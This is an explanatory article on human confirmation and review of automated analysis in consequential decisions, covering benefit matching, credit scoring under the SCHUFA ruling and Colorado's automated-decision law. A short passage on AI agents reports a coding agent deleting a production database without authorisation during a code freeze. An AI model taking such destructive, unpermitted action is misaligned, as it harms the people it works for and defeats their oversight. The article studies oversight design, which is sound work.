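# Human confirmation for automated analysis that may drive consequential decisions

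## Where a person can step in between data and decision

Automated analysis is the use of software to score, rank, flag or summarise people and cases using data about them. Employers use it to sort job applicants, lenders to judge credit applications, and governments to find benefit payments that may have gone to the wrong people. The results often inform consequential decisions, which are those with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, for example on their work, credit, housing, benefits or care. Human confirmation means that a person must approve some part of this process before it can continue. Regulators and companies often require it as a safeguard, but they differ on what the person should review and when.

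Timing matters because people can correct only errors that already exist and that they can see. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, since a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. That is right for a mistake about one person, but it is usually better to step in earlier when the mistake is in the instructions the software follows.

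### One run from start to finish

In this invented example, a benefits office compares what 40,000 claimants said they earned with income records from the tax authority every month. The software flags 2,000 of them as overpaid. Of those flags, 1,800 are right and 200 are wrong, though the office does not know that at the time.

The office first writes a specification of what the software is to do. It gives the question (who received too much money last month?), the population (all 40,000 claimants), the data, the matching method, the threshold (flag anyone whose recorded income exceeds the declared figure by more than £100) and the intended use (caseworkers will decide whether to reduce the next payment). The next step is the run, a single execution of the analysis. The software pairs each declaration with an income record, subtracts the declared figure from the recorded one and produces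 an output for every claimant over the threshold, in this case a flag with an estimated overpayment. Release happens when the flags become available to a caseworker, or to another computer system that acts on them. The office then makes the decision and reduces the payment, and the claimant may appeal after noticing the reduction.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split such a process into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the benefits office, the first two stages are done entirely by software, which loads the records, pairs them and subtracts. A caseworker selects the decision, and the payment system then carries it out automatically. It is therefore more useful to ask which stages the office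 has automated than whether the whole process is automatic. Decision selection is the hardest stage to classify, because the office's flow chart would look the same whether the caseworker weighs the flag against other evidence, which makes it an advisory output, or nearly always follows it, which makes it a decision-driving one.

### Three points at which a person can act

In pre-run confirmation, a person approves the specification before the run starts. In output review, a person examines an output before a decision based on it takes effect. In an appeal, the claimant asks the office to look again after the decision has taken effect.

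Suppose an official types £10 instead of £100 as the threshold. The mistake affects all 40,000 cases, and anyone who reads the specification can see it before the software runs. After that, it is hard to spot. A caseworker who opens one flagged file finds that the claimant's recorded income is £14 above the declared figure, so the flag looks correct. Only someone who looks at the total and wonders why there are so many more flags than usual this month would suspect the rule.

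HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, made a mistake of this kind in 2025. It was matching Child Benefit claims against airline travel data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. A 2024 pilot included an early check of Pay As You Earn, the payroll tax system, but HMRC removed that check for the first rollout in August 2025. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that the removal led to many more eligible people losing their payments. By October HMRC had suspended payments for an initial 23,794 claimants, and over the rollout it stopped payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. It had made no formal risk assessment of the change. The auditors did not object to the matching itself, which saved £60 million, and they encouraged HMRC to keep trying new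 approaches. But a person who compared the pilot's specification with the rollout's could have noticed the missing check before HMRC suspended any payments.

A record can be wrong even when the specification is correct. If an employer files one claimant's March salary twice, for example, nobody could find the error before the run without checking 40,000 income records by hand. The error affects one person and shows only after the run, when a caseworker compares the flag with a payslip.

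In the benefits office, the payslip is essential because a salary filed twice may look exactly like a real pay rise on the caseworker's screen, and a second caseworker with the same screen would be no better placed to tell them apart. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that if two cases leave identical records inside a system, nobody who reads only those records can distinguish them. For example, a bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Adding more checkers who read the same text does not help, because only a search of the literature can settle the question.

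American law has required this sort of outside check for decades. The U.S. Code defines a "matching program" to include computerised comparisons of records used to check eligibility for federal benefits or recoup payments, which is roughly what the imaginary office does. In 1988 Congress prohibited agencies from suspending, reducing or ending a benefit based on a match until an officer or employee "has independently verified such information". The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* lists two further duties, to notify people that a matching programme uses their information and to let them contest its accuracy. The 1988 Act also has something close to pre-run confirmation. Agencies can continue a matching agreement for another year if the programme will run unchanged and each party certifies in writing that it has kept to the agreement. Such a condition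 would have drawn attention to HMRC's missing payroll check.

Staff can also be assigned to review outputs without actually doing so. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax office income data with what welfare recipients had reported, much as the imaginary office does. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised volume over accuracy. A review's value depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct. If the benefits office's caseworkers catch 60 per cent of the 200 wrong flags, 80 claimants still lose money they should have had, compared with 200 if the caseworkers approve everything.

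An appeal can correct nearly any error in the appellant's own case, including a bad threshold, but by then the rent may already be late. It also depends on the claimant noticing the error, understanding the letter and having the evidence. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the Child Benefit rollout between August 2025 and February 2026, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. Complaints can also reveal faults in the specification if someone reads them together. After problems emerged in mid-October, HMRC put the payroll check back, reinstated some payments automatically and let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone. In effect, claimants had found a fault in the specification about two months after an official could have found it.

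### What "completed without review" can mean

Organisations often promise not to complete an analysis without human review. This promise is ambiguous because "complete" could mean finishing the run, releasing its outputs or acting on them.

If the benefits office's run finishes overnight and the flags stay in a closed file until a manager has looked at them, no claimant is worse off, and the manager can delete the file. Review before release is a stricter safeguard than it may appear, because outputs begin to influence people as soon as people see them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to anchoring bias, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. A caseworker who reads "overpaid by £340" at the top of a file before reviewing it is therefore more likely to agree with that figure.

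If the office sends its flags straight to the payment system, they take effect on release, so the last chance to review them is before then. If it sends them to caseworkers, there is time between release and action, which the office can extend. HMRC did this when it relaunched its matching in March 2026, and claimants now have a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends payment. This gives time to find errors, but leaves much of the checking to claimants rather than officials.

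Sometimes the first action taken on a system's output already causes the harm. The EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search. Officers may release a wrongly identified suspect as soon as a human has assessed the case, but the person has already been arrested. A rule that requires human review therefore needs to state which action must wait for the review.

### In the loop and on the loop

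A process has a human in the loop if it cannot pass a set point until a person acts, and a human on the loop if it continues by default and a supervisor intervenes only when something seems wrong. The difference matters when the person does nothing. If the responsible caseworker is off sick, for example, the first process holds flagged cases until she returns, while the second cuts the payments on schedule.

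People use "human in the loop" loosely, partly because the phrase has several origins. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training data.

A process that waits for a person may still give that person very little influence over the result. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify arrangements by how far the person's answer can change the result. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, a machine that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and halting the machine does not count as an output. If the person can only approve or stop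 the process, there are no real questions, and they call the arrangement trivial monitoring. They call it an endpoint action if there is one real question at the very end, and an involved interaction if there is more than one, possibly with no fixed limit.

In the benefits office, a manager who can only approve or cancel the whole batch of 2,000 flags is doing trivial monitoring. A caseworker who decides what each claimant owes is performing an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, staff would answer questions while the matching is still under way, such as whether two differently spelled names belong to one person, or which month a late bonus should count towards. Chiodo and colleagues class trivial monitoring as human on the loop, even where the software waits for approval, so their classification of the manager differs from the definition above. They accept that the power to stop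 a process is a crucial safety role. They favour involved interaction because the questions reveal something of how the machine reached its result, but they also note that when several people's answers have shaped one flag, it is hard to tell whose answer caused a wrongful cut.

Any of these arrangements can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. The caseworker sometimes confirms a flag even though a payslip in the file contradicts it, or overlooks an overpaid claimant because the software raised no flag. A review that covers only flagged cases cannot catch the second error, because nobody opens the other 38,000 files. Expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, radiologists at all levels of experience became less accurate when the AI suggestion was wrong. The EDPS concludes that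 if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

### Agents that choose their own data and methods

The imaginary office's software does the same thing every month. By 2026 organisations were also using agents, systems built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks and choose data, tools and methods as they go. An official might ask an agent to find last month's likely overpayments. The agent then chooses the income tables, how to match names and how large a gap matters. A person could read and approve the software's £100 threshold in advance, but an agent may not set its threshold until halfway through the run.

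In such a case, confirmation before the run covers less of the analysis. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing the output does not make up for this, because AI systems make errors in patterns that people do not detect by looking at the output alone. Developers commonly respond by having the agent ask for permission as it works, but people pay less attention when they have to approve too often, a problem known as approval fatigue. Their position paper relies on other researchers' studies, and some of its most direct evidence concerns programmers supervising coding agents, so it is uncertain how closely caseworkers would follow the same pattern.

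Li and colleagues treat the problem as one of spacing checkpoints. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all earlier steps were correct. A stretch of *L* steps between checkpoints is then entirely correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. To keep that probability at or above a target τ, the designer can allow at most ln τ / ln *p* steps per stretch, rounded down. With *p* at 0.95 and τ at 0.5, this comes to 13 steps, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checkpoints. If each checkpoint repairs a faulty stretch 99 per cent of the time, the chance that any of the eight lets an error through is at most 3.8 per cent. These values are illustrative, and the bound depends heavily on the repair rate. With a repair rate of 60 per cent, the same formula gives a bound of about 82 per cent.

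Li and colleagues also want a check before any irreversible action. They cite a case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database without authorisation during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. An agent with access to the benefits office's payment system would need a check immediately before it changed anyone's payments, even if it reached that point on its second step.

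## When an output stops being advice

The benefits office's flags are advisory only if caseworkers can reject them in practice. A flag that largely determines the decision is decision-driving, even if the office calls it advice. A flag that is advisory when caseworkers have payslips and half an hour for each file could become decision-driving if they had only the flag and three minutes.

### The counterfactual test

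The office can find out which kind of output it has by applying a counterfactual test, which means asking whether the decision would have changed if the output had been different or if there had been no output.

The office needs to ask whether the outcome would change if the output were different, and whether it would change if there were no output, because the answers can differ. Suppose a file contains a payslip that plainly shows an overpayment, and the software flags it. Without the flag, the caseworker would have ordered the claimant to repay anyway. But if the software had marked the file as correct, she might have closed it without looking at the payslip. The reverse can happen if staff investigate every flagged file regardless of the estimated sum. Changing the estimate from £340 to £900 then makes no difference, but removing the flag means nobody opens the file.

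The counterfactual test complements Chiodo and colleagues' test for whether a person is answering a real question. A caseworker who can enter any amount is answering a real question because her answer can change the result, even if she has copied the software's figure every day for a year. The counterfactual test checks whether her answer depends on the software's.

### Why agreement proves little

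When caseworkers accept 90 per cent of flags, they may be deferring to the software, or the flags may usually be right. An auditor cannot tell which from the acceptance rate alone.

In the example from the previous section, 1,800 of the office's 2,000 flags are right and 200 are wrong. A caseworker who judges every file correctly would accept 1,800 and reject 200, for an agreement rate of 90 per cent. A colleague who rejects every tenth file without reading it would have the same rate. But her 200 rejections would include only about 20 of the wrong flags, so about 180 people would lose money they should have kept, and about 180 real overpayments would go uncollected.

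A low agreement rate does not prove independence either. Someone who believes the software's estimates are too high and takes 10 per cent off each one never agrees with it, but her figures depend entirely on those estimates. Staff and software may also agree because the developer trained the software on the staff's past decisions and it learned to copy them.

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to sort people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS describes as a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but frequent agreement does not prove it, because officers who judged each suspect independently would also have often agreed with a good tool. The EDPS also cites observers who noted that the scores guided decisions on whether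 to charge suspects or release them onto a rehabilitation programme. This is better evidence of influence, though it does not show how many decisions would have been different without the tool.

### Withholding the output

The office can separate the two explanations by hiding the flag in some cases. Suppose it takes 400 flagged cases and divides them at random into two groups of 200. Caseworkers see the declarations, income records and payslips in every case, but they see the flag and the estimated overpayment in only one group. They order recovery in 170 of the cases where they see the flag (85 per cent) and 120 of the cases where they don't (60 per cent).

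Because the office divided the cases at random, both groups should contain about the same share of real overpayments, so the software's accuracy cannot explain the gap. The flag changed about 50 of 200 decisions, or 25 per cent. With groups of this size the estimate is fairly rough, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 33 percentage points.

The office should mix ordinary unflagged files into the test, because hiding the flag achieves nothing if caseworkers know that the software flagged every case. It should also give every caseworker some cases with the flag shown and some with it hidden, so that stricter staff don't handle more of one group than the other.

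One in four is also a net figure. If a flag makes some caseworkers more lenient, perhaps because they distrust the software, it changes more than one in four decisions. With these numbers, the flag could change at most 55 per cent of decisions, 40 per cent towards recovery and 15 per cent away from it. It seems more likely that a flag rarely makes anyone more lenient, in which case one in four is about right.

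The experiment measures how much the flag influences caseworkers. To learn whether that influence is good, the office needs to audit the cases afterwards. Suppose an audit finds that 20 people in each group owed nothing, and that caseworkers ordered recovery from 4 of them without the flag and 17 with it. Then 37 of the 50 extra recoveries were correct and 13 were wrong. The flag raised the recovery rate by about 21 percentage points among people who owed money and by 65 points among people who did not.

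The flag is hard to classify because it largely determined the outcome for people who owed nothing, although three-quarters of claimants would have had the same result with or without it. An office that looks only at the average could treat the flag as advisory and miss the cases in which its staff most need to disagree with the software.

The office can run the test without losing any valid recoveries. After caseworkers record their decisions in the cases where it withheld the flags, the office can show them the flags and let them reconsider before anything takes effect. The test uses only the first decisions, because the flags can influence the second.

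Many offices will never run such a test. The EDPS proposes a presumption of "automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the deployer treats the system as if it operated autonomously. The EDPS adds that this is not a legal interpretation or a claim that every recommendation system makes decisions. A practical advantage of the presumption is that it doesn't reward an office for not running the test.

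### "We only supply the score"

Influence is harder to trace when one organisation produces the output and another acts on it. The supplier can then argue that it makes no decisions at all. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A decision is the act that grants or refuses something, such as a loan.
2. The client performs that act, and the supplier has no dealings with the applicant.
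3. The client is free to weigh the score against other evidence, or to ignore it.
4. Legal duties concerning automated decisions fall only on whoever makes the decision.

It would follow that the supplier has none of those duties, however its clients use the score.

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, relied on a short version of this argument in a case that reached the EU's highest court. In July 2018 a woman applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused the loan. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA's database held no negative payment entries about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it had used and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description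 of its methods but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the main legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 prohibits decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and are based solely on automated processing, except where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

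The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, rejects the supplier's conclusion. The bank had refused the loan, but the court held that calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability can also be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and the court relied on its preamble, which states that a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone.

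When the court considered the bank's freedom to ignore the score, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that too low a score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The court therefore held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

The court also reasoned that if these duties fell on the bank alone, the applicant would generally be unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it would not have made an automated decision, and the bank generally could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court described this as a gap in legal protection that would let companies circumvent Article 22.

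The court applied the words "solely automated" to the calculation of the score, which involved no human judgment, rather than to the bank's handling of the application. So even when a loan officer looks at each file, the score can still fall under Article 22 if the officer's decision depends on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) observes that the court considered this dependence when discussing the score's effects, though it arguably belonged under the question of whether there was a decision at all.

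### What "draws strongly" requires

The Wiesbaden court asked about a client that "draws strongly" on a score. The CJEU accepted the phrase without setting a percentage. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* interprets the judgment to mean that a score can play a determining role without being the only factor, and stresses that the result depends on what the national court finds about the refusal.

Refusing almost everyone with a low score does not by itself show that the score decides the outcome, for the same reason that a high agreement rate does not. A bank might refuse these applicants because most of them also have low incomes or large debts. But PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* recounts the Wiesbaden court's observation that a poor score nearly always led to refusal even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. This suggests that the same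 applicants would have received loans with better scores, but it concerns only low scores. A bank that uses a score as a minimum requirement may still refuse someone with a good score because of her income, so the score can be decisive for applicants below the minimum and advisory for those above it.

Critics found the judgment hard to apply. An article on Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does. The GDPR requires some information to be disclosed before processing begins, when the supplier may not know how its clients will use the score. The article suggests treating every credit bureau's score as a decision, citing the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes bureaus disclose scores regardless of their later use. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, objects that the judgment leaves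 open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

Both objections have force, but a supplier can reduce some of the uncertainty by asking clients how they use its scores and writing limits into their contracts. In this case, the score came from a scorecard made specifically for TeamBank's loans, so SCHUFA knew who the buyer was.

German courts soon disagreed over what proof was needed that a score had decisively influenced a decision. PayTechLaw reports that the regional court in Leipzig considered an abstract risk of such influence sufficient. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed it unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, because SCHUFA is central to the credit market and clients pay for its scores. It awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg instead required specific evidence that the score had determined the decision in the claimant's own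 case. The headnotes to OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) state that Article 22 protects people only from being subjected to an automated decision, not from the mere creation of a probability value.

The Leipzig approach would classify an output by what clients could do with it, so nearly every score would count as a decision. The Munich approach is closer to the counterfactual test, but claimants need evidence that is usually in the bank's files, and they cannot apply again without the score to compare the results.

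The Wiesbaden court decided the original case on 19 November 2025. PPC Land reports that the court applied Article 22, although TeamBank had argued that the score was only one factor among many, including income and debts. The court reasoned that a bank would use a scorecard made for one type of loan only if standard scores predicted too little, so the special score must carry substantial weight. The bank's use of this scorecard shows that it valued the score, but not how many of its decisions the score changed.

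Defending an output as "one factor among many" can be misleading even when the description is true. A bank might refuse anyone who fails either an outside score or its own internal one. Suppose that of 100 refused applicants, 70 fail both scores, 15 fail only the outside score and 15 fail only the internal one. Removing either score alone would change only 15 decisions, so each looks like a minor influence, yet the two together determine all 100 refusals. A withheld-output experiment would need to hide both scores at once to detect this.

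The court required SCHUFA to explain which data had produced the applicant's score, rank the factors by influence and describe how changes in the data would alter the result. SCHUFA did not have to publish its formulas. An applicant can use such an explanation to test, to a limited extent, how different data would have changed her score, but she cannot learn from it what the bank would have done if her score had been better.

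Two supreme courts have since addressed how much influence an output must have to count as a decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), treats profiling as a decision when it decisively guides a third party's action and thereby significantly affects the person. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned judgments in favour of four people who had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores, and sent the cases back. A court in Dresden had ruled for them without establishing whether the scores had decisively influenced anyone's decision about them.

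The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, a claimant needs to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a refusal followed at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Timing is weak evidence of cause, since the company may have refused because of the applicant's income. The presumption is more defensible as a rule about who must produce evidence, because companies can examine how they treated similar applicants with better scores, and applicants cannot.

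A German law taking effect on 20 November 2026 will remove this hurdle for explanations. Reuters reports that SCHUFA will have to explain its calculations whether or not a score has led to a refusal, which is close to what Verfassungsblog proposed. The score's influence on the decision will still matter for any supplier whose duties depend on Article 22. Such a supplier can still rely on the argument that it only supplies the score if its clients actually weigh the score against other evidence, but not if they are formally free to do so and in practice do not.

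### Outputs that decide whom people look at

A decision-maker sees flags and scores and could in principle reject them. But some outputs influence decisions by hiding people or cases from the decision-maker, or by determining which ones get attention.

An employer might receive 500 applications and use software that ranks them and shows the hiring manager only the top 20. Nobody opens the other 480. The manager chooses freely among the 20 and often passes over the top-ranked applicant. The ranking may well be advisory for those 20, but it determines the outcome for at least those of the other 480 whom the manager would otherwise have chosen.

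Chiodo and colleagues' example of a route planner helps show why the manager's freedom can be misleading. A driver who is offered several routes has a real choice, but only among the routes the planner has left on the screen. The EDPS similarly warns that a system can steer people by filtering the options it presents.

A test confined to the shortlist would miss this. The employer could instead give a few places on each shortlist to applicants drawn at random from the hidden group, without telling the manager which ones they are. Suppose that over many vacancies the manager wants to interview one in four of the highly ranked applicants and one in 20 of the others. The ranking is clearly informative, but a typical shortlist of 20 contains 5 people she would want to interview, while the hidden group of 480 contains 24.

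The employer may still have good reason to keep the software, because the manager may not have time to read 500 applications. The effect of removing an output depends on what would replace it. If she would otherwise read only the first 20 applications to arrive, the software has replaced an arbitrary filter with a better one. Its output still drives the decision about the applicants it hides, and the employer should treat it as a decision-driving output.

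Selecting people for checks works similarly. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that often ran to tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned over the wider affair in January 2021.

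Selecting which families to check can change who gets hurt even when every reviewer decides correctly. Under a narrow reading, the model would still be advisory because it did not order any repayments. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 10 per cent of the families in each have made a paperwork mistake. An authority checks 5 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other, picking families at random within each. Its staff find every mistake in the files they open and invent none, so they order repayment from 50 families in the first group and 250 in the second. A study of the reviewers' accuracy would find nothing wrong, and anyone who compared the number of repayments might conclude that the second group made more mistakes.

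The Dutch model was only part of the cause. Some investigations began with suspicions about a childminding agency, and the authority applied the law so strictly that parents who could not prove a small part of their costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. That strictness also made being selected for a check so dangerous. Selection would have mattered much less if it had only led an official to quietly compare two records.

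The counterfactual test therefore has to cover two steps. The score drives the decision to check a family if the authority would not have opened that family's file without it. Whether that decision is consequential depends on what the check involves, such as a suspended payment or a demand for old receipts, and on how likely the check is to end in a penalty.

An authority with more files than its staff can check has to select some of them, and relying on tip-offs or officials' hunches can be less fair than using a model. Even if selection counts as driving decisions, the authority can continue doing it, but human review of the selected files cannot be the only safeguard. Staff could also check a random sample of files, which would show how many mistakes the model misses and whether it selects people from some groups more often than their error rates justify.

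### Omitted facts and group totals

A summary can settle a case even if it contains no score or recommendation. Suppose a caseworker uses a language model to condense a 60-page file into one page. Every sentence in the summary is accurate, but it omits a letter in which the claimant's employer admits filing her March salary twice. The caseworker reads the page, reasonably concludes that the claimant was overpaid, and reduces her benefit. If the summary had mentioned the letter, the caseworker would have decided differently.

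Chiodo and colleagues list incomplete outputs among the failures that occur when people and machines interact. This omission is hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. It is also hard to tell whether having no summary would have been better, since a tired caseworker might have missed the letter in the full file.

The withheld-output experiment is poorly suited to detecting omissions that are rare but decisive. If 2 per cent of summaries leave out a decisive fact, a group of 200 cases will contain about four of them. Even if all four change the decision, the overall result moves by only two percentage points, far too little to detect in groups of that size. The office would learn more by re-summarising closed files whose deciding document it already knows and counting how often the summaries omit that document. A summary is advisory only to the extent that its reader also consults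 the file or can learn in some other way what it left out.

Some outputs are not about any individual. A council dashboard might show that 31 per cent of people who finished one job-training programme found work, compared with 45 per cent across all programmes. If the council then ends the programme, 600 people lose their places. This affects them as much as an individual decision would, but Article 22 fits the case poorly because it protects people from decisions that evaluate something about them personally.

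The council votes only once, so nobody can divide its decisions into two groups. Earlier records may help. If the council had already announced the closure for budget reasons, the dashboard only provided a justification. If members had intended to renew the programme until they saw the figure, and had little other evidence, the dashboard drove the decision. A more deliberate method is to ask members, before they see the result, how they would vote if it were 31, 38 or 45 per cent. A member who would close the programme at all three figures is not relying on the result. People do not always vote as they predict, but answers given beforehand are harder to adjust to suit the result.

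If the council does depend on the figure, an error in how the dashboard counts jobs could be very harmful. Suppose it counts only jobs within the city, while many of the programme's graduates find work in the next town. All 600 people would lose their places because of that rule, and none of them could appeal by pointing to an error in their own file.

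## How the law tests an output's influence on a decision

Few companies will withhold outputs at random to measure how much their software influences decisions, so laws use tests that a company can apply from its own records. Colorado, California and the US federal government consider how much weight an output had in the decision, as the European court did in the SCHUFA case. Under the EU's AI Act, the test is what task a system performs. Under guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the test is whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation.

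These tests can produce different results for the same software. If an employer uses software to rank 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50 files, some of the tests also produce different results for those 50 people than for the other 950.

### Colorado's "materially influence"

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that the state never put into practice. It concerns software that processes personal data and produces an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Almost any scoring tool fits that description, so the Act imposes duties only where the tool "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

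An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in it and affects the outcome, for example by scoring people or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The second condition resembles the counterfactual test but is broader, because the Act also counts outputs that meaningfully alter how someone makes a decision. The Act could therefore apply if a recruiter sees a high score, skips the usual second interview and hires someone she would have hired anyway.

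If the law applies, the employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. After rejecting someone, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong data, such as a missing year of employment, but not the score itself. She can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

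This review is a form of appeal because it happens only on request, after a decision. The Act does not require anyone to review an output before the decision takes effect, and it does not stop employers from relying on scores. Employers covered by the Act mainly have to explain and reconsider their decisions.

The Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This exclusion could cover the one-page summary that left out the employer's letter about the duplicated salary, even though the omission decided the outcome of the claimant's case. It would be harder to apply to a summary that also judges the person. For example, a tool is summarising when it reports that an applicant has had five jobs in six years, but it is making a prediction if it adds that she is unlikely to stay.

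The Act also excludes technology for fraud prevention. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, according to the state's Department of Law, the Act does not apply to state and local governments. It would therefore not apply to the benefits office if the office were in Colorado, even though the Act lists public benefits among its fields.

### Two definitions of a trivial factor

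The Act does not define how much weight makes a factor more than trivial. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) presents two possible standards for public comment. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental, and it does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not substantial, which may be the case when independent factors played a significantly larger role.

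The difference matters when an output has a small weight in a close decision. Suppose an employer gives two finalists scores out of 100 for an interview, a work sample and a software assessment, then combines the scores.

| Finalist | Interview (45%) | Work sample (35%) | Software (20%) | Total | Total without software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 80 | 70 | 40 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Ben | 76 | 70 | 75 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

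In the last column, the interview and work sample keep the same relative weights. Ben gets the job with the software and Ana gets it without, so an assessment with a fifth of the weight decided the outcome.

Under Standard 1, the Act would almost certainly apply. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview and work sample, with four-fifths of the weight, played a significantly larger role. That would be true of the scoring formula, but it would not help Ana. A test based on weight is easier to apply than the counterfactual test because the employer can read the weights from its own formula, but it can miss cases in which an output changes the decision.

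### Once the decision-maker has seen a score

Both August standards included the same presumption of material influence. It applied to outputs such as ranks, scores and recommendations when three conditions held:

- The output concerned the individual about whom someone was making the decision.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it screened the information available to her.
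- It was consistent with the outcome.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* observes that this description fits most applicant-screening tools and résumé-ranking software.

An employer could rebut the presumption with different evidence under each standard. Under Standard 1, it could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before receiving the output, decided against the output, or never viewed it. It could also show that another documented, consistently applied factor, such as a minimum grade average, determined the decision. Under Standard 2, it could show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and subject knowledge to decide on that basis.

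A judgment recorded before the score arrives is the best of this evidence because the score cannot have influenced it, just as if the output had been withheld in that case. An independent review done after the score arrives is weaker evidence, since the recruiter may already be anchored to the score. Evidence that she never viewed the output can also mislead, because a ranking may already have determined which files she received.

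The department revised its proposal in October after reviewing more than 60 comments. Mondaq reports that the revision added two questions to the analysis: whether internal materials include instructions for staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the tool processes data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review herself. Both are useful because they can be answered from an employer's records, without reconstructing what a recruiter was thinking. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the October standard as closer to California's, but with the presumption added.

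### The rules Colorado adopted

Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. The new presumption covers a score or ranking "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). In hiring, the deployer is the employer.

The presumption seems to have become broader since August. The drafts required the output to be consistent with the outcome, but Staney's account of the adopted rule does not include that condition. It instead lists a decision inconsistent with the output as evidence an employer can use to rebut the presumption. If the software ranks an applicant first and the recruiter rejects him, the August presumption would not have arisen. Under the adopted rule it apparently does, and the employer has to point out the disagreement. The disagreement is weak evidence on its own, since a recruiter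 can also reject a recommendation without reading the file.

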